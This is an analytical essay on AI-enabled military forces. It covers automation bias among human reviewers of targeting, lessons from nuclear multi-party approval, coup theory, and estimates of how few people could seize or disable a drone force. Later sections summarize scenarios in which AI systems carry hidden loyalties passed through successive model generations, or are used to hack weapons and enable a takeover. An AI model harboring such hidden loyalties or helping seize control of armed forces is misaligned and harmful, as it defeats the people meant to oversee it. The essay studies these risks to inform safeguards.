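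Professional skill helps reviewers catch wrong recommendations, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

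People can be misled by a wrong AI recommendation even when the task is easy. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. On one type of pattern, the error rate was 4% when people worked alone and 35% when an AI gave them the wrong answer.

### Soldiers who discount the software

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found no sign of automation bias among 81 Australian officer cadets. In 2024 the cadets watched videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot with a remotely controlled gun. Some videos had correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software. Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

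The cadets could see the rifle, camera or phone, and the researchers had told them that labels might be wrong. In one set of videos, they made the correct decision less often when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, so a correct label could have helped them. They apparently ignored correct labels as well as incorrect ones. With only 81 cadets, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

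A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found that soldiers were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a replica of a real targeting system, according to Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). This difference in willingness disappeared when participants received more detailed information, Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

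This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. An officer who rejected a fifth of the AI's targets at random would look averse to algorithms, yet the remaining list would contain about the same proportion of errors.

The result also seems to conflict with reports that some Israeli units in Gaza spent only seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations. But those units reportedly had permission to accept its lists, and some were under pressure to find more targets. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army instructs its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from that instruction, even if no individual officer has automation bias.

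### What officers say they trust

Surveys of more senior officers measure attitudes instead of decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions of the scenario, which randomly varied details such as the AI's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation.

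On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.59 for AI with moderate precision and 0.70 for AI with maximum precision. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence or protecting forces than for strikes. They also preferred some human control to full autonomy, and international regulation increased their trust.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them, perhaps because a superior wants the weapon or the alternatives seem worse. Skeptical officers might therefore not block a faction's strikes, even if a government is counting on them to do so.

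### How often reviewers overrule a wrong recommendation

The table shows how often people who would otherwise have been right stayed right after the AI gave them a wrong answer. The figures are rough estimates calculated from published averages. The aircraft figures assume that people were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice.

| Reviewers | Task | Share who stayed right |
|---|---|---|
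| West Point cadets | Identify an aircraft | 89% |
| Young adults in nine countries | Identify an aircraft | 65% |
| People without a warning about AI errors | Classify patterns of cells | 68% |
| Participants in the simulated drone strikes | Remember whether a place held enemies | 47% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Read a mammogram | 55% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Read a mammogram | 25% |

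In these experiments, people overruled bad advice most often when they were good at the task and could see the evidence, and least often when they lacked experience and the evidence was ambiguous. A targeting officer who sees clear live video may be more like the West Point cadets, while one who sees only a name and a score has even less evidence than the radiologists had.

These rates could be lower in a real headquarters. Participants in the military experiments made about a dozen decisions each, so fatigue and boredom had little time to set in. Reviewers may also relax when software is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

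Newer AI may also be more persuasive than the simulated advisers in these tests. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

On the other hand, real officers might be more careful than people answering a survey, because an officer's mistake could kill someone. The West Point cadets got their small course credit for finishing, whether or not their answers were right. A real headquarters also has lawyers and colleagues who might catch an error, but superiors there might demand faster approvals. None of the experiments put reviewers in a working chain of command.

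The experiments also did not measure the influence of whoever sets the software's threshold for marking people. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers reject half of the mistakes, so 50 get through. If someone lowers the threshold and the list grows to 1,500 people with 350 mistakes, 175 get through even though reviewers still reject half. They would have to reject about 86% of the mistakes to get back to 50.

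The aircraft experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice. So they don't show how often a reviewer would notice a target the software had failed to mark.

### Warnings, explanations, training and time

The simplest remedy is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. In the cell-pattern experiment, a warning reduced the error rate when the advice was wrong only from 35% to 32%. It helped more in a later phase, when the error rate was 15% with a warning and 24% without. The robot in the drone experiment also told people it could be wrong, and they still deferred to it most of the time. A warning may have made the Australian cadets too skeptical, since they also disregarded correct labels.

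Another option is to make people decide before they see the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment in which this helped trainee teachers. Deciding first is unlikely to be enough for targeting, because participants in the drone experiment also answered first and then reversed most of the answers that differed from the robot's. It would also slow down work with software like MSS, whose main attraction is that it marks possible targets before an analyst has looked for them.

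Explanations made Israeli personnel more willing to act on AI advice and, according to the researchers, encouraged them to evaluate it more thoughtfully. That should help if the recommendation is sound, but an explanation could also make a false target more convincing, particularly if both come from the same corrupted data. Kahn and colleagues note that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

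The evidence for training is more promising but not conclusive. West Point cadets, who study both military decisions and AI, resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But some of their advantage could come from the kind of person who attends the academy. They also took the test three years after the comparison group, so some could come from greater familiarity with AI by 2025. Very experienced radiologists also did better than inexperienced ones, but wrong advice still misled them often.

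More time would probably help, but the aircraft experiment gives only a rough idea of how much. People switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined less time with worse images. The time limits differed by only three seconds, so the result doesn't show how much an officer would gain from ten minutes instead of 20 seconds.

None of these experiments identifies a measure that reliably makes serving officers reject more wrong targets. An army could look for one by slipping false targets into exercises and counting how many its reviewers reject under different training, warnings and time limits. It would need to guard the individual results, because a faction could use them to find the officers who approve almost anything.

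## What nuclear weapons show about requiring several people's consent

Several people have to act before a nuclear weapon will work, so stopping a bad order doesn't depend on one alert reviewer. Engineers have built part of that requirement into the weapons. This is an example of *multi-party approval*, the requirement that more than one person or office consent before anyone can take an action. The American record of it goes back more than sixty years and includes both the rules and the military services' objections.

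### The always/never problem

Leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when they give a lawful order, and to never explode by accident or without authority. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. The *always/never problem* is that measures serving one aim often hurt the other. If a general can launch without a code from Washington, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by destroying Washington, but a rogue general can also start a war. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones.

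Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) distinguishes two ways of controlling nuclear weapons. Under *assertive control*, the central leadership keeps the ability to use them, while under *delegative control* it gives commanders that ability in advance. War on the Rocks notes that states have moved back and forth between the two. The distinction is mostly about effective control, since a president can keep sole formal authority while a general holds everything needed to launch.

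### Locks, split codes and the two-person rule

Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found nuclear-armed planes with German or Turkish pilots in the cockpit and a single young American sentry carrying a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield planned to shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission.

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the correct code. Some early versions were mechanical combination locks over the socket for an arming plug. Later versions disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock, and it stays disabled until a weapons plant rebuilds it.

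In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American troops. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things the locks might do: stop a psychotic individual, meet the legal requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and make weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them. Wiesner thought the available locks would help with the individual and the troops. But he thought they couldn't fully protect against an organized group, which would have the time and skill to work around them, unless engineers developed weapons that destroyed themselves when tampered with. Of Wiesner's cases, the organized group is the closest to a faction.

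Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If headquarters gave it to the officer guarding the weapon, control would be the same as before the lock was installed. A PAL therefore moves control to whoever has the code, so the rules about who gets the code matter as much as the hardware.

The services had reasons to resist the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for those long-range missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. When the missile silos did get an unlock code, it was reportedly eight zeros. The Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles, which were hard to steal and hard to reach by radio. Locks also let the military disperse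 weapons in a crisis without losing control of them, and this added freedom helped persuade the services.

Codes can also divide control between people. With a split code, two people each know half the combination. Missile crews have the missile but need a launch code from outside. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, explains that two officers at Titan II missile sites had to turn their keys at the same time, and that the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. According to Radiolab (2017), the two officers on a missile crew each decoded a launch order and then checked that their results matched.

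The *two-person rule* covers anyone with access to a nuclear weapon, including mechanics. At least two screened people must be present, and the Department of Defense requires each to know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorized action. A software factory would fail this test if it let engineers approve a colleague's update without understanding it, even if every update had two signatures.

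### Eisenhower's instructions and the Soviet Perimeter system

Before Kennedy's locks, Dwight Eisenhower had chosen *predelegation*, which means authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. According to Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, commanders could use them only after a major attack on the United States or its forces, and only if there was no time or no way to get a decision from the president. The attack on American forces didn't have to be nuclear. Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions.

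Predelegation makes code locks pointless for the commanders who receive it. As Feaver and Geers explain, a commander who may have to act after Washington is gone needs everything required to give a valid order. The same commander can therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below. Control then depends on the commander's integrity and reading of the conditions. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack, which Eisenhower's conditions didn't clearly allow.

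Commanders may also have more control over nuclear weapons than the public assumes. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian militaries held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, despite the belief that they had to get them from their presidents. It isn't publicly known whether any American commanders still have advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

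The Soviet Union automated more of the process. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, could order a nuclear counterattack after the leadership was dead. In Blair's account, the general staff first activates the system by sending part of the unlock codes to a radio station. If the station's sensors then detect nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the general staff, the station sends a launch order to special rockets. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, so local crews have no part in the launch.

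Accounts differ on whether anyone can stop Perimeter. Blair describes a small team that carries out mechanical procedures. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed people familiar with the system, told KPBS (2009) that it passes the ability to launch to a junior official in a bunker, who could presumably decline. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, September 2026) cites one of Perimeter's developers as saying that an upgrade had made it possible to skip the final human decision once the system is active. That is one person's claim, relayed by a prominent opponent of the Kremlin.

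The claim came amid reporting about the bunker that houses part of the system, including Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) agrees that Russia recently completed a big upgrade there but points out that the country had never switched the system off. He sees no evidence that the upgrade changed the basic principles of Russian command.

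Thompson makes a reasonable case that Perimeter was a safety measure, because leaders who know that retaliation is assured can wait to find out whether a radar warning is real. But the system gets that benefit by removing the missile crews, who might have refused to launch. If Blair is right, the general staff and a few technicians could launch the missiles without them, and a drone force that runs on standing orders would have the same weakness.

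### What this would look like for an AI-enabled force

The most useful idea to borrow is that no single person or office should be able to change a force's behavior alone. For software, separate chains of command would have to approve an update or a change to a threshold before anyone could make it. The military and the supplier could each hold a cryptographic key, and weapons would reject any update that lacked both signatures. An independent office could keep its own copy of the logs. Buying from separate suppliers would limit how many systems one bad update could affect, and local units could have a way to disconnect a system that was behaving strangely.

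Governments have adopted parts of this:

| Safeguard | In use or required in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several approvals | Directive 3000.09 requires them for most new autonomous weapons but not, in general, for updates or threshold changes. |
| Keys divided between military and supplier | Ukraine and SpaceX each run part of the Starlink whitelist. NSPM-11 requires government approval for a supplier's material changes but doesn't give suppliers a say over the government's. |
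| Independent logs | Palantir describes an audit log on its platforms, but it isn't clear whether any public rule requires an independent copy. |
| Separate suppliers | The Army moved the other way when it chose a single data layer, led by Anduril, for two divisions. |
| Local disconnection | Operators of supervised autonomous weapons can break off an attack. Ukrainian brigades can fly their drones without the defense ministry's software. |

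American nuclear rules go further. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, keeps responsibility for the safety, security and control of the weapons divided between two cabinet departments. For work such as assembly, it requires two independent safeguards against every credible path to an accidental explosion. It also requires protecting the weapons' software and chips from subversion by "internal or external sources", whereas NSPM-11's ban on interference doesn't cover insiders.

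The order also lets contractors stop work on a nuclear explosive that they judge unsafe, but they can't veto its use in war. A similar rule for AI would let a supplier refuse to sign an unsafe update but not switch off a system during a battle, which might satisfy both the Pentagon and its suppliers.

### Many drones, frequent updates and broken links

Warheads are few and rarely change. A large army may fly hundreds of thousands of drones, many of them only once, so a separate code for each would be unmanageable. Having a second office review software updates is more practical. If a force uses 50 software products and updates each every two weeks, it makes 1,300 updates a year. At two working days per update, the second office needs about 12 full-time reviewers. Good engineers are hard to hire, but a force that spends billions on software could plausibly employ 12 for this work.

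Delay is a bigger problem, because a brigade can't wait two weeks for a signature when Russian jamming defeats a drone's control link. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the record of a 2017 hearing, Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their superiors don't understand. Ukrainian technicians already reprogram drones near the front. They could probably replace a locked flight computer too, whereas thieves can't easily rebuild a warhead. Locks would slow a faction that had seized drones, since its technicians would have to alter them one at a time, but wouldn't make the drones useless.

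One compromise lets units make certain changes on their own, such as moving to a new radio frequency, but requires outside consent for changes to what a weapon attacks. Feaver and Geers similarly conclude that in cyber conflict, authority granted in advance is easier to justify for defense than for attack. The distinction isn't always clear, because an administrator who isolates a supposedly compromised unit to protect the network may be cutting off the troops defending the government.

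Drones must also keep working when communications fail. A drone that needs a code from headquarters to attack is useless when its communications are jammed, so the army has to unlock it before takeoff, perhaps for a limited area and a few hours. This is predelegation, and as with nuclear weapons, it depends on the commander's integrity. Requiring consent for software updates avoids this problem because nobody needs to install one in the middle of an attack. A force could therefore require several people's consent for updates while delegating strike decisions to commanders.

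### Vetoes and replaceable keyholders

Anyone whose consent is required can also block a decision. Suppose three offices hold keys to a system and each is reachable 95% of the time. If all three must consent, they can act about 86% of the time, and one disloyal office can block an urgent repair. If any two are enough, they can act more than 99% of the time, and a faction needs two offices to block a change or push one through. Requiring two of the three looks better for most updates, provided the offices are independent. If all three answer to one under secretary, a faction may need to control only that official.

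A locked warhead is usually safe, but a locked drone force may be unable to stop a faction's infantry from taking the capital. Letting each unit disconnect its own weapons carries the same risk, because the power that lets loyal soldiers refuse to take part in a coup also lets disloyal soldiers refuse to stop one. It is still safer than letting one office disconnect every unit's weapons.

The rules requiring several people's consent also don't apply to the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the 2017 hearing, said that once the military has verified the order, there is no way to revoke it. The two officers in a missile silo check that an order is authentic, but this doesn't establish that it is wise or lawful. Some reformers want a cabinet member to confirm certain launch orders. Feaver told the senators that this raises constitutional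 questions, and War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* calls requiring several people's authorization "a bad idea". Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, treats how far to concentrate the decision at the top as a question for all nine nuclear states.

General Robert Kehler, who had commanded American nuclear forces, testified at the same hearing that the military doesn't blindly follow orders and must refuse illegal ones. The same duty applies to someone who signs software updates. But if a president, a defense secretary and the officers below them agree on an unlawful order, every keyholder may sign. Multi-party approval gives each keyholder a chance to refuse, but a refusal blocks the order only if superiors can't quickly replace that person with someone who will sign.

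## How few people could seize an AI-enabled force

A minister who dismisses a keyholder for refusing an order needs other people to accept the dismissal. During a coup, nobody can be sure who will accept it, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this uncertainty largely decides the outcome. His theory implies that much of an army only has to stand aside, which helps in estimating how many people a faction would need.

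### Coups as coordination games

Singh sees a coup attempt as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", a definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Singh rejects two older explanations, one that treats coups as battles, which the stronger or more skillful side wins, and one that treats them as elections among officers, who back the side they prefer. Singh interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. Orbach (2017) writes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of them said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive.

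*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) expresses this kind of reasoning mathematically. Let A be the share of potential participants who join, and let θ be the regime's strength, measured as the share needed to overthrow it. The coup succeeds if A is at least θ. Anyone who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, so joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above k/(b + k).

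Suppose officers would each lose three times as much from a failed attempt to overthrow the regime (k) as they would gain from a successful one (b). They would then join only if they were at least 75% sure of success. If each officer has a very accurate but slightly different impression of the regime's strength, the model implies that the regime falls only if the share of officers needed to overthrow it (θ) is below b/(b + k), or 25%. A regime that 30% of the officers could overthrow would survive, because too few of them would trust the others to join.

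Software could change the outcome by lowering θ, the share of officers needed to overthrow the regime. If software did enough of the work to reduce θ to 20%, the same officers with the same motives would now succeed. If θ were zero, the regime would fall even if nobody else joined.

Singh collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and sorted them by the plotters' rank. Coups from the top usually involve generals. Those from the middle involve majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, and those from the bottom involve captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers. Singh found that the chance of success rises with rank. He attributes this to senior officers being better able to convince others that the coup has already won.

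*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) makes a similar distinction in a newer set of 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and other officers in 29%. Officers are classified by position rather than rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was only a colonel when he pushed aside a general in Egypt in 1954, but he counts as elite because he sat on the ruling junta. By this logic, a fairly junior official at the center of government might be better placed to seize power than a general at a distant base.

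Rank may also help because, as Sutton (2016) points out in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, senior officers may simply have more force at their disposal. But colonels usually have more direct control of fighting units than generals do, and Capozza (2026) says in *When Coups Win* that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower. In Capozza's model, plotters act only when their chances justify the risk, so the success rate stays near one-half whether coups are common or rare. If software made coups easier, the first sign might therefore be more attempts rather than a higher success rate.

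### Moscow in 1991 and Ankara in 2016

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The top military officers supported them, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, and they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance from the Russian parliament. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were elderly men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment because they had become almost certain that their troops would disobey the order. The coup collapsed soon afterward.

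The plotters of Turkey's failed coup in July 2016 also lost control of the story. They occupied a major television station but had a newscaster read an anonymous statement. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that the statement lacked credibility because a general who shows his face must believe he can win. The plotters also failed to shut down CNN Türk in time, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used it to address the country through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup.

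Orbach thinks this case weakens two of Singh's conclusions, that the first broadcast is crucial and that street protests don't matter. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that beliefs matter more than Singh allows. In Japan in 1936, for example, a coup by junior officers was doomed once the emperor, whom the army considered divine, ordered his generals to crush it. These criticisms are fair, but the basic mechanism still holds, since every officer knew from the emperor's order what the other officers were going to do.

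A shared military platform could serve some of the purposes that television has served in coups. Singh distinguishes broadcasts, which viewers know others are watching, from Twitter, which mostly spreads information privately. A map that tens of thousands of staff have open is more like a broadcast. If it falsely showed most of the army supporting a coup, each officer might believe it and expect the others to believe it. But officers also have phones, as Erdoğan did, so a faction that controlled the map would still struggle to control what they heard.

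### Rival forces as a safeguard

Many rulers protect themselves by *counterbalancing*, or dividing armed power among competing organizations, such as an army, a presidential guard and a militarized police force. The rival forces must report to the government separately from the military chain of command (Hamilton College, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*). De Bruin (2018) tested this strategy in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using data on many countries' security forces and 16 case studies. Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gave some soldiers a reason to resist. It did less to stop the forces from coordinating.

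A presidential guard resists a coup partly because its members stand to lose their jobs and status if the army takes over. Drones have no such motive, so splitting them into two fleets does little to prevent a coup unless the people who run the second fleet have their own reasons to resist and can act on them. A guard that depends on the army's data layer may look independent on a command chart but have no way to fight if the army's administrators suspend its accounts.

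Counterbalancing may make the regular army resent its rivals enough to attempt a coup, which can lead to civil war if neither side gives way. The favored units may also turn on the government. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026) argue in *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* that American counterterrorism strategy is raising the risk of coups in West Africa, and discuss the attempt in Benin in December 2025. A separate command for drones, such as the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, could similarly either counterbalance the rest of the armed forces or become the best-equipped faction within them.

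### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The report describes three ways AI could remove that check.

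One way for a few people to seize an AI-enabled force is to build it to be openly loyal to one leader. When robots and drones replace soldiers, someone has to decide whose orders they follow. A head of state who is legally commander in chief can plausibly insist that they obey him. In a crisis, the military may field the machines before anyone has settled what they should do if the leader gives an illegal order. The leader doesn't need to be planning a coup when the machines are fielded, because they will still obey him if he decides on one later.

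An AI system could also appear to serve the army while secretly working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that developed it. In Forethought's scenario, the executive first replaces human researchers with obedient AI systems, then tells those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Each generation passes the loyalty to its successor, until one of them designs software for weapons. The army's inspectors may test the weapons carefully and still find nothing, because the tampering happened years before the army bought them.

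The last route is exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. Once AI does most AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead, and only a few executives or officials might be allowed to use its AI's most dangerous abilities. They could use those abilities to hack an army's drones, plan a political takeover or secretly design and build an army of their own.

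These routes can reinforce one another, since an executive with exclusive access to the best AI could hide a loyalty that weaker AI couldn't detect. The plotters also wouldn't need the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that 10% of automated forces could be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This follows from Singh's theory, but it depends heavily on the other 90% staying inactive.

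### What today's software already allows

Forethought says all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. AI has advanced a lot since then, but the full versions of these scenarios still need machines that can replace soldiers in large numbers, or factories that can build an army with hardly any workers. A lasting hidden loyalty would also have to survive retraining and work in situations its author hadn't foreseen. Researchers have already trained models with hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions, but they have not come close to producing a drone force that can carry out a coup for someone it secretly obeys.

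Seizing a force by hacking is closer to being feasible. In 2026 Anthropic initially withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anyone with exclusive access to such a model would have an advantage over defenders who hadn't yet fixed the flaws it could find. Taking command of many different weapons at once would still be much harder than breaking into some of them.

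Other methods, such as suspending accounts, falsifying a target database or cutting a satellite link, need no advance in AI. But they mostly disable a force or mislead the people in it, and don't give a faction crews willing to attack their own government.

### Counting the people

A rough count shows how much these differences matter. It compares a brigade of soldiers with 1,000 drones and asks how many people would have to join a plot. The numbers are illustrative and depend on these assumptions:

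- The brigade has 3,000 soldiers in six battalions, each with five companies of 100. The brigade commander and every battalion and company commander have to pass on the order.
- The drones are autonomous weapons that need no pilots. They are already armed, charged and in position.
- The drones' software normally prevents attacks on the country's own forces. The faction therefore needs an officer who can issue a valid order, an engineer who can change the software and an administrator who can install the change.
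- These are three different people, and no one else checks their work.
- Under two-person approval, one person outside their chain of command has to approve the order and another has to approve the update.
- In the last case, four suppliers each provide 250 drones with entirely separate software. One headquarters commands all four fleets, but each has its own engineer, administrator and person who approves updates.
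- One ground-crew member can recharge and rearm ten drones.

| Force | People who have to join the plot to seize it | Others who have to keep working or obey | People needed to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade of soldiers | 37 officers | Most of the 3,000 soldiers | 1 commander, if everyone obeys an order to stay in barracks |
| Drones on one data layer | 3 | 100 ground crew, for repeated flights | 1 administrator |
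| The same, with two-person approval | 5 | 100 ground crew | 1, or 2 if a shutdown also needs approval |
| The same, split among four suppliers | 14 for all four fleets, 5 for one | 100 ground crew, or 25 for one fleet | 4, or 8 if shutdowns also need approval |

The number of people needed drops from 37 officers and thousands of soldiers to three almost entirely because of the assumption that the drones need no pilots. Based on CSIS's count for Ukraine, flying 1,000 small drones at once would take at least as many people as the brigade has. So with most of today's drones, software reduces the number of people needed to find targets or disable a force much more than the number needed to attack.

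A commander can often choose the engineer and the administrator, but the two people who give two-person approval answer to someone else. Requiring their approval is therefore a stronger safeguard than adding only two people would suggest. If one person held all three credentials, it would also raise the number of people needed to seize the force from one to three.

Splitting the drones among suppliers also helps less than the figure of 14 suggests. A faction could gain control of the only working drones with eight people: five to seize one fleet and one administrator to disable each of the other three. Requiring a second person to approve every shutdown would raise the total to 11, but it would then take longer to isolate a hacked fleet. This is a good reason to protect the power to disable a force almost as carefully as the power to command it.

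The four suppliers may also be less independent than they look. Forethought warns that if AI from one developer designs most military systems, those systems may share weaknesses or hidden loyalties. One compromised model could then do what would otherwise take four separate engineers. Forethought therefore recommends using AI from several developers to build military systems. This is stricter than buying from several contractors, who could all use the same developer's AI.

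### What each group would lack

A senior commander already has the authority to order an attack and, according to the coup data, the best chance of persuading other officers. But the commander lacks access to the software, because the engineers and administrators usually work for someone else. If a command combined operations with acquisition, all three people in the second case might work at its leader's headquarters, and two-person approval would then be the main obstacle to a seizure.

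A central staff may supervise the administrators and be able to replace them, as Feinberg's memo on Maven suggests. But most of its members can't lawfully order a unit to attack, and field commanders might ask why an order hadn't come through the usual chain of command. A defense secretary who joined the plot would remove that difficulty, because the secretary is in that chain and also oversees the technical offices.

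Engineers could fill two of the three roles and might be able to disable the force on their own. But they lack a valid order and, just as important, a believable claim to be in charge. Captains and sergeants find it hard to convince an army that they have taken over the country, and software engineers would probably find it harder, so they would be more useful in a coup led by someone else.

A contractor can write the update, and may be able to install it if it also hosts the system. Even then, the update would usually reach only the contractor's own products, and no officer has a duty to obey the contractor's chief executive. A hidden loyalty to the chief executive could in theory overcome these limits, since the weapons would take orders from the executive directly. The contractor's power to take command therefore depends more on future AI than the other three groups' power does, although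 its power to disable a system may not.

With current technology, the most dangerous partnership is probably between a senior commander and the people who administer the network. The commander can tell the army whom to obey, and the administrators can make it hard for anyone to organize resistance.

### Objections to such small numbers

Drones need batteries, ammunition and repairs, so three people couldn't keep 1,000 of them flying for a week. They might not have to if the coup succeeded within hours. Ground crews could also unknowingly help by preparing the drones for what they thought was an exercise. But they would find out once the attack began, and most of the drones would soon have to land and be serviced again. If the crews refused, the faction would have to hope that everyone gave up after the first flight.

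Forces outside the system could make such a seizure unlikely. Police officers, infantry and reservists don't need a data layer to guard a building. Capozza argues that influence in a coup comes from weapons, command and being close to the action, and that more people without these add nothing. On this view, a few armed units near the capital matter more than a large army far away. These units also have to know that others will resist, so independent radios and telephones are worth keeping even if the military's main network is better.

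Plots with fewer people are easier to hide. Suppose the leader fills one of the roles, and each other member has a one-in-ten chance of reporting the plot. The chance of staying secret is then 81% for a group of three, 66% for a group of five, 48% for the group of eight that seizes one fleet and disables the rest, and only about 2% for 37 officers. Real plotters get around this by telling most officers nothing until the coup has begun and counting on them to join. That is harder with software, because an engineer has to change it beforehand, and a colleague or a test might find the change.

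Refusal could also be built into the machines. Forethought proposes training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to take part in coups. The Soviet plotters gave up because they expected their soldiers to refuse, so machines that reliably refuse might prevent an attempt from starting. But a vision model that marks trucks doesn't understand orders and can't judge whether they are lawful. A more capable model could, though it might be wrong or be deceived about who the lawful president is. Forethought acknowledges that it isn't clear what an AI system should do when different authorities disagree about the law. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic also suggests that armed forces will resist buying software that can overrule them.

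Even a faction that controlled every drone would need the rest of society to cooperate in order to govern. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that had the weapons but faced such widespread dissatisfaction that the country returned to a more democratic system. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could eventually replace many of the people whose cooperation a regime needs. For now, AI can take over a good deal of office work, but a government still needs people to run its hospitals, power stations and police.

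This limits what a small group could do after winning more than it limits the harm its attempt could cause. Brewer (2026), in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, counts more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950 and observes that they rarely bring the promised gains and tend to lead to more coups. A faction of eight might be unable to govern a country for even a month and still leave it with a dead president, a divided army and 1,000 drones that nobody trusts.
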